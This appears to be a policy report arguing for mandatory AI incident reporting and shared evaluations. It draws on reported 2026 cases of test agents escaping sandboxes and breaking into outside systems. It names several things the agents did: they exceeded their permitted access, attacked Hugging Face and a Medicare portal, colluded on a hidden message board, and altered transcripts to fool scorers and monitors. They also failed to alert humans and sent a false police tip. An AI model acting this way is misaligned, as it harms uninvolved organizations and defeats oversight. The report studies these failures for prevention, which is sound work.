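# Mandatory incident reporting and shared evaluation infrastructure for frontier AI developers

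## What incident reporting and shared evaluation mean

Incident reporting is the practice of recording what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, with a hazardous technology and sending the record to people who can act on it. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done this for decades, but it is new in artificial intelligence. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the European Union mandated it for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Shared evaluation means that companies use the same tests and software on their models, or let the same outsiders test them, so that anyone can compare the results.

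Incident reporting and shared evaluation belong together because both address the same kind of waste, which this report calls duplicated discovery. One company learns of a failure only after experiencing it and keeps quiet, and then the next company learns of it the same way.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. Many of these models now work as agents, AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task. An agent is usually a model plus ordinary software that lets the model run code, open web pages or send messages. Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting anything real. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a model or its safeguards go wrong, rather than a single event such as an agent deleting a customer's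 database. One example is a tendency among agents to delete things whenever someone vaguely asks them to "clean up".

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, and its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes benchmarks from red-teaming. Benchmarks are standardized, repeatable and mostly automatic. In red-teaming, testers, usually human, act as attackers and look for flaws. The taxonomy also distinguishes tests of a model's full abilities, with the safeguards off, from tests of how well the safeguards hold. An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model through tests, records what it does and scores the result. A third-party evaluator is an outside organization that tests a developer's models or reviews its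 safety evidence.

### From event to lesson

Before other developers can learn from an incident at one company, someone must detect it, record it, notify those affected, report it to a government, investigate the cause, repair the fault and share the lesson. US federal guidance covers much of this process. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sorts ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It has no separate stage for learning by other developers, though the tenth practice, sharing information publicly, can serve that purpose.

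Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, is testing a new agent one night on a long data-analysis task. The sandbox is meant to be isolated, but someone has left a network route open. The agent runs short of computing power, finds a server at a university laboratory and, without being told to, moves part of its work there. Nobody is hurt, but the laboratory's own jobs run slowly until morning.

Larkfield may never notice, because the agent finished its task with a good score and good scores don't trigger alarms. Automatic monitoring misses many incidents in practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

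Or an engineer does notice, a week later, but the record is gone because Larkfield wipes every sandbox after use. Wiping is sound security, and the federal guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, but wiping also destroys the evidence unless the firm has first saved the logs elsewhere. Wei and Heim note that firms afraid of lawsuits may also keep less documentation on purpose.

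If the logs survive, Larkfield has to find out whose server it was and write to the owner. It will be tempted to let the matter go because the laboratory has not complained. But the laboratory may have spent a day blaming its own students, and even if its staff suspected an AI agent, they might not know which company to call. This is why the guidance tells developers to set up channels for receiving reports from outsiders.

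Larkfield's lawyers correctly conclude that the company need not report the slow server to the government, because the statute covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophes. Narrow wording has also limited the reporting of data breaches. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent, according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim review.

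An investigation can also stop too early. The network was misconfigured, which explains how the agent could reach the server but not why it treated a stranger's machine as available. Another developer would most want to know the second part. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method in which investigators examine the agent's training data and learning methods, then its prompts and tools, then errors such as misreading the request. If Larkfield closes the route and leaves the training alone, the agent may well do the same thing through the next open route. A tendency in a model shows up only some of the time and is harder to remove than a hole in a network.

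Finally, even a perfect report doesn't help other developers if the agency that receives it has no duty to pass it on, or no staff to read it. A rival with a similar sandbox may then leave the same route out open. Reports can also end up scattered across agencies. Wei and Heim found that 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 incident-reporting requirements for cybersecurity, some of them duplicates. For AI, systems for sharing reports barely exist yet. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term, still lists the sharing of incident information under future work.

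### What sets off a report

Larkfield's lawyers were reading a rule with a harm-based trigger, one that applies only once injury, damage or another listed harm has occurred. A behavior-based trigger applies when a model does something specified, whether or not harm follows. Most official definitions have been harm-based, including the European Union's. California's law is mostly harm-based too, with an exception for certain deceptive behavior by a model. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), offered a working definition that required an AI system's use or malfunction to have "caused harm", with a separate category for attacks on AI systems. Federal thinking had shifted by October, when NIST and its partner agencies were defining a "control incident" by what the agent does against its operator's limits, even if nobody outside is affected.

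The argument for the behavior-based trigger is that whether an agent's behavior causes harm depends partly on luck. If the server had been scheduling operations at a hospital, Larkfield's agent might have hurt someone by doing exactly the same thing, and a harm-based rule would have required a report only afterwards. The argument against it is that the reportable behavior is hard to define, because agents constantly do small things that nobody asked for. If the threshold is too low, the agency will get more reports than it can handle. If it is vague, companies will argue their way out of reporting, as Wei and Heim say car manufacturers did when the US road-safety regulator had not made clear which defect documents they had to hand over.

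A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim place it on a scale that fits the example well, though they count near misses as incidents, alongside events that do harm. The open network route is a hazard, which becomes a live situation when the agent starts work in that sandbox. If the agent tries the laboratory's server and the login fails, that is a near miss. If it gets in and the laboratory loses a night of computing, that is a harm event. The failed login is a near miss when judged by harm, but it may already be a full incident when judged by the limits Larkfield set.

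Events that cause no harm are worth reporting mostly because they are so much more common than those that do. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Another estimate from medicine is that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. Nobody knows whether the ratios are similar in AI, and it would be hard to find out because, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Banks have had one reason to collect theirs for two decades. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the Basel II rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management.

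### Public databases and the OECD framework

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI incidents, takes submissions from volunteers, and human editors decide what goes in. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in it. 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most submissions were news articles, and most contributors the researchers heard from forwarded stories they happened to read about AI failures.

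The database's definition of an incident includes "near harm", so Larkfield's night would qualify, but it would be left out because the information would not reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which the harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize it as an AI failure, a record has to survive and reach a person who will report it, and the database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. Events inside a company's test environment mostly drop out before a record reaches someone willing to report it, because the only people who hold the record work for the company.

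Events that do affect the outside world can be missed even earlier. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and the department heard of it in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). For more than two months the police had the tip but, it seems, didn't know that a machine had sent it, so no reporter could have written about it.

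Press-based counts are also hard to interpret. A total can rise because AI systems are doing more harm per use, because more people are using them, or because journalists have become more interested in the subject.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection, which gathers its entries automatically from the news and so has the same blind spot. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 criteria from four existing schemes to 29. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, the identity of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The form has a box for people who work for the system's developer, and its severity scale begins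 at "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

A Larkfield engineer could therefore describe that night on an existing form, but nobody has to fill it in. The framework sets a data format that countries may adopt, and it leaves their own reporting rules in place. Its compulsory fields are better suited to counting incidents than to preventing them, because the system's name and version are optional, as are the steps to reproduce the event, which a tester would ask for first.

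### From report to test

Before release, developers can test only for failures that someone has thought of. Incident reports add failures that nobody anticipated, and Hoefer argues that a body of these records gives evaluators "actual behavior to test for".

Using Larkfield's report, a third-party evaluator could build a sandbox containing a decoy server that clearly belongs to someone else, and set a task that needs more computing power than the agent has. A test harness would run a model through the task 500 times, log every action and count the runs in which the agent uses the decoy. Developers could then measure how often their own models repeat the behavior seen in the single incident. They would need to use the same harness, because an agent's tools, time limits and instructions all affect what it does, and results from different versions of the test would not be comparable.

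This works only if the report is detailed, but detail makes companies nervous. A candid account sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is as useful to a plaintiff as to another developer. This is why it matters whether a report is public or goes confidentially to an authority that restricts who may read it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standardized reports avoid narrative and use coarse categories, to protect privacy. But no evaluator could reconstruct the events of Larkfield's night from "unauthorized access, low severity". To avoid this problem, the same paper suggests varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, a court or someone who has to reproduce the event.

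A shared test can also uncover past incidents. Suppose a rival of Larkfield's runs the new test, and its agent uses the decoy in 15 of the 500 runs. The rival had believed its models never did this. Its engineers search their old logs for the same pattern and find that an agent used an outsider's machine for an afternoon in the spring. No alarm had gone off, because nobody had known what to look for. The company now has its own incident, several months old, and needs to notify the machine's owner.

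## The Hugging Face incident and its investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident resembled the fictional one at Larkfield but was much larger. OpenAI did not realize its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. By then, Hugging Face had shut the intruder out and announced the break-in, but it did not know whose agents were responsible.

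The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents used previously unknown flaws in an internal software service to reach the internet, then got into Hugging Face through exposed login credentials and further flaws there.

### From the first signs to the public statement

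Most of what outsiders know about the early signs comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Its table of events begins on April 20, when an agent wrote a file of its own to the service that supplied agents with software packages. On May 12 an agent in a training run couldn't find a file that its task required, so it left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents came across such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team saw both the message board and the internet access.

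On June 27 a security monitor flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw the message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic brought down the package service, and this time responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents had a new message board running the next day.

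OpenAI told JFrog, the vendor of the package service, about the software flaw on July 6, a day after opening the incident. Software companies have an established routine for reporting such flaws, but OpenAI had none for reporting the agents' behavior. One of its teams had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it separately in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time that it existed.

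The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday, July 11 to Monday, July 13. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the attack with monitoring software that uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts. Hugging Face locked the agents out on Monday, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on July 16. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

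On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later an OpenAI monitor raised an alert that agents in the evaluation were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. Once the two companies had specific details to compare, they connected the intrusion to the evaluation within a day.

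OpenAI (2026) announced its part on July 21, ten days after the first break-in and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw the message board. Hugging Face had cut the agents off in less than three days and told the public three days later. OpenAI said in its announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI's later report treats the activity behind that alert as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The report lists no alarm raised about the attack while it was under way.

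The announcement left most questions open, and three days later Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete. In updates on July 28 and 29, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that two outside research groups would assess the models' behavior. California's reporting law did not require any of this because the attack "did not meet the threshold", a state official told a hearing covered by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public account therefore depended on what the companies chose to publish and which outside groups OpenAI allowed to assess the models.

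### Six days at OpenAI

The two groups were METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous frontier models are, and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt is from Redwood. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They originally planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

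The investigators' main records were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

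The agents did not report one another. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did so. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers before the attack, within hours of finding each other. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about the automatic scorer, so that they could fool it when it checked how they had obtained their answers, as they expected it to. OpenAI had never switched such a check on, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

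The evidence on motive is more mixed than this summary suggests. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as also interested in solutions or other agents' runs, but the investigators had no time to check its labels carefully. OpenAI's August report still describes agents looking for solutions online. The difference in motive nevertheless matters for designing a test based on the incident, because a developer who had read only the July statement would guard the answer key and might never test whether an agent that already has the answer will attack someone else to cover up how it got it.

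### Incomplete records, altered records and AI readers

At first the investigators had about 80 transcripts, and then some 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple, transparent search. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them, and they estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

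They learned only on that third visit that some transcripts were partly false, because agents had found a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained such alterations. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its report would have relied on a minority of the evidence and missed the tampering.

All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. This is only partly reassuring, because a reader would miss a skillful alteration. The investigators argue that there is a large gap between these experiments and fully concealed tampering, and that they would expect to have seen cases in between. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Agents could also have edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had regained administrator control of the system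 that held it the day before.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, is hard to reconcile with this. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the difference. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

Three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days, or even six months, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and in another case it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

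GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, and an internal research model accounted for the rest. When GPT-5.6 Sol read a transcript, it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in it. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the plan. The investigators caught no outright lying by the AI readers, but say they might have missed it.

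Using another developer's model would have removed one conflict of interest, though OpenAI might well have refused to send its most sensitive records to a rival. Hugging Face had faced a similar problem when the commercial models it first tried would not analyze the attack logs. Their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. METR and Redwood ran into the same kind of filter until OpenAI switched it off for them. Future investigators should arrange for a suitable model beforehand.

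### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The period left out the message boards of May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. For that period, the two sides agreed to investigate seven questions about what the agents did and why. They excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. They also excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

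Under these terms, the investigators had no mandate to ask who made the June 27 decision to let the run continue, or what those responsible knew. The decision fell within the period under investigation, but the questions set for the investigators did not cover it. Another developer could learn a good deal from the answers.

OpenAI's own 37-page report covers part of this, and its account of the causes includes both the evaluation and the training. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join in. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that cheating had increased as training went on and that the scoring had sometimes rewarded it. In one run, the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents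 had risen sharply.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and METR and Redwood did not check it. Faster alerts would not have been enough by themselves, because the June 27 alert did reach people. The more important change is a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

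The report also has gaps. It doesn't explain the reasoning behind the June decision, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report also omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. An outside tester would need that prompt to repeat the evaluation.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told Mission Local that the outside researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's organizational failures. Calvin said the open question was "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

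A broader objection is that the inquiry should not be called independent at all, because the company under investigation chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected the first records and decided whether the investigators could come back. The company could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing.

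The investigators nevertheless stand by their conclusions, and they have reason to. They told OpenAI that its data were incomplete, and it gave them more. They published an explanation of the attack that differs from OpenAI's. They also state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The terms therefore restricted the choice of questions more than they weakened the answers. The findings about the agents' behavior rest on evidence that the investigators tested themselves. They made no findings about OpenAI's conduct, which does not imply that they approved of it.

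### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had described a much deeper inquiry in late July, at about the time it was settling terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. The worst incidents would get a root-cause investigation, which would examine why the failure happened, including how training and working conditions produced it. Independent researchers would lead the investigation or at least review it in depth.

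Such an investigation would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. The August inquiry answered most of these questions, but not the last. The investigation would then examine causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause or only this instance of the behavior.

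The second group of questions requires far more access than METR and Redwood had.

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps and some alterations |
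| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The first row matters most because a transcript only shows what an agent did once. Someone who can run the model can change one condition at a time, for example by making every task solvable or removing the message board, and see whether the agents still attack. OpenAI had a good reason to restrict access to a model that had just helped break into another company, but doing so also stopped outsiders from running these experiments.

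Permission to search the training data would be harder to negotiate. Training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and OpenAI redacted even minor technical details from the August report on grounds of intellectual property. Yet the training data probably contains the explanation for the behavior. OpenAI has already searched its training runs and published charts of the results, so the work is feasible, but outsiders cannot yet verify what it found.

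Another difficulty is that a warning that arrives after several months may come too late for other developers, who run similar evaluations every week. METR suggests narrower initial investigations that would give the public and other companies the basic facts sooner. The August inquiry can serve as an example of such an investigation. A fuller one could still follow, because OpenAI says it moved the research model into restricted storage.

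## Similar failures at several companies and the cost of finding them separately

By the time OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, one of its agents had already broken into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Models that Anthropic was testing had broken into several companies, and one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. As far as the published records show, neither developer had noticed any of this. Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions of their own. These cases can help test the main argument for mandatory reporting, which is that it would keep developers from having to discover the same failures separately.

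### The other cases of 2026

Anthropic's intrusions happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a piece of data on a simulated network and a model tries to break in and retrieve it. The models' prompts said they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was online, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. A third scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one and stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth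 intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Mugglehead, a small news site, puts the total at ten runs when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is included. In one run, an agent invented several identities to get malicious code accepted into a widely used open-source project, but researchers stepped in before it succeeded.

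Other cases involved no break-in. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had directed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, to random websites with instructions to complete tasks there. One site carried an appeal for witnesses to an unsolved killing, and the model submitted an invented sighting. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed.

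Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

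Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. An error by a testing partner gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's models entered three companies' systems, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| Company and event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
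|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three intrusions, the earliest in April | July 24, in a search of old test records | July 27; one of three organizations still not reached on July 30 | July 30 |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion, in January | August, while collecting records for METR | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Anthropic: nine runs in UK AISI's tests | By AISI, in its own testing | Not established | August 4, by AISI |
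| Anthropic: one visa form in May, 19 in August | In a review of test records | Early October | October 9–10 |
| Anthropic: false police tip, July 18 | September 28, in test logs | October 7 | October 9 |
| Meta: intrusion into another company | Not established | Not established | August 5 |
| Google: intrusions into three companies | Not established | Not established | September |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, June 19 | By August 12, in a search of old records | September 10 | About September 24, by Australia's prime minister |

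The dates of the visa forms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the date of the notice to the police comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Anthropic took much longer to find these events than to announce them. It took 72 days to notice the police tip and another 11 to disclose it. The earliest of its first three intrusions went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks, but the public heard of all three within six days of their discovery. The January intrusion went unnoticed in the records for at least six months. OpenAI's delays in the Medicare case were more evenly spread. It logged the breach within 54 days and took another 29 to tell the agency, and the public learned of it two weeks later.

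Outsiders rarely caught what the developers had missed, though Hugging Face did. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything, and neither had the Philadelphia police.

Even when a company sends a warning, it can be slow to reach the right people. OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

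### Discoveries that followed another company's disclosure

Anthropic's intrusions are the clearest example of one company's disclosure leading to another's discovery. Anthropic began searching its old records on July 23 in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR. The January intrusion was in that set, so OpenAI's announcement also led to its discovery, though less directly.

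The evidence on Meta is only suggestive. Anthropic publicly urged other developers to run similar reviews on July 30, and Meta made its disclosure six days later. Meta's statement, quoted by Reuters, likened its case to "previously reported instances with other companies". Meta may have looked for the problem after reading about the other cases, or it may already have known about it. The established facts about Google's case don't settle this question for Google either.

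OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of old runs, probably because of its own Hugging Face incident rather than anything a rival published. The police tip and the visa forms turned up in Anthropic's records at least two months after the July disclosures, and no particular announcement from another company explains the timing. The only firm evidence that one company learned from another therefore comes from Anthropic, though it covers four separate intrusions.

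### The argument against duplicated discovery

The argument has four premises. Different developers' systems fail in similar ways. Finding a failure is expensive, or happens only when it harms someone. A developer that hears about a failure from another can prevent it, or at least find it sooner. Companies will share too little of this knowledge unless they are required to. If all four hold, a reporting requirement can prevent harm that voluntary disclosure would not, provided the agency receiving the reports passes the lessons on.

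#### Whether developers share failure modes

Models from four developers entered outsiders' systems during tests, which is good evidence that the developers share some kind of failure, though exactly what they share is less clear. Anthropic's and Meta's models had an internet connection that nobody had intended, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit a software flaw to get out, and AISI had deliberately allowed access. The agents were more alike in what they did once they were online. In the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail, agents pursued their tasks through other people's systems.

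AISI's results are useful because the same institute observed unsanctioned actions by both an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Anthropic also built tests from its own incidents and those of other companies, including one inspired by parts of the Hugging Face attack. In Anthropic's replica of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. Those percentages cover only Anthropic's models. If other developers ran the same tests, they would learn much more about how widely the failure is shared.

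The same behavior can have different causes, even within one company. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, and similar edits to the evidence made little difference until the proof was unambiguous. Models from different developers may therefore show the same failure, such as attacking outsiders to finish a task, while engineers at each company have a different cause to remove.

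The Medicare breach suggests that the failure is also broader than Anthropic's cases implied. On September 9, Anthropic wrote that the behavior in its intrusions was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. By then, OpenAI had known for four weeks that one of its agents had broken into a government portal while researching medical spending. Anthropic may well have been right about its own models, but it presumably didn't know about the most relevant case at another company because OpenAI had not yet made it public. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, a milder version of what the OpenAI agent had done in June.

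#### What a discovery costs

Several of these failures were discovered through incidents that harmed outside organizations, none of which had agreed to take part in a test. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 used a security company's credentials to get into its database. The Medicare breach occupied Services Australia's security staff for days and led the government to set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

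Searching old records took relatively little work, at least once Anthropic knew what to look for. Its July search took two days. A later, much wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe. Explaining the behavior took more work. Anthropic reran models from chosen points with altered evidence, questioned them afterwards and examined their internal activity, but could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case.

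Other failures did little harm before they were discovered. Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the intrusions. Preventing another batch of incomplete visa forms would not, on its own, justify a new law. The false murder tip is more worrying as a near miss. Its notification email went to spam, but a detective who believed the tip might have wasted time on an innocent person.

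#### What another developer can use

The events of July show that a warning can be useful even if it has few details. Anthropic began searching its own records more than a month before OpenAI's technical report came out. It needed to know only that agents in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet, which gave it something specific to look for.

However, a company that responds quickly to one way its tests can affect outsiders may still miss others. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, but its agents filed 19 visa forms in August, evidently in other tests that still had live internet access. By October the company had turned off such access for its internal tests. The broad search that Anthropic reported on September 9 had looked for cases as serious as the intrusions. The police tip from July came to light almost three weeks after that report. Anthropic may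 have judged the tip too mild to include, or the search may not have covered the relevant run.

An early explanation can also be wrong. On July 30 Anthropic described its models' intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A developer that acted only on the July account would have closed its internet connections and left its training unchanged.

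This is a reason to share findings twice, first as a fast warning and then as a correction when the investigation is further along. The later account included a result that any developer using similar monitors could check for itself. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too.

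#### How much companies share without a requirement

Anthropic's conduct in July counts against the claim that companies share too little. It published three embarrassing incidents within a week of finding them, although the affected organizations had not noticed them. It has also given METR access to its staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI's announcement, which prompted Anthropic's search, was not legally required either.

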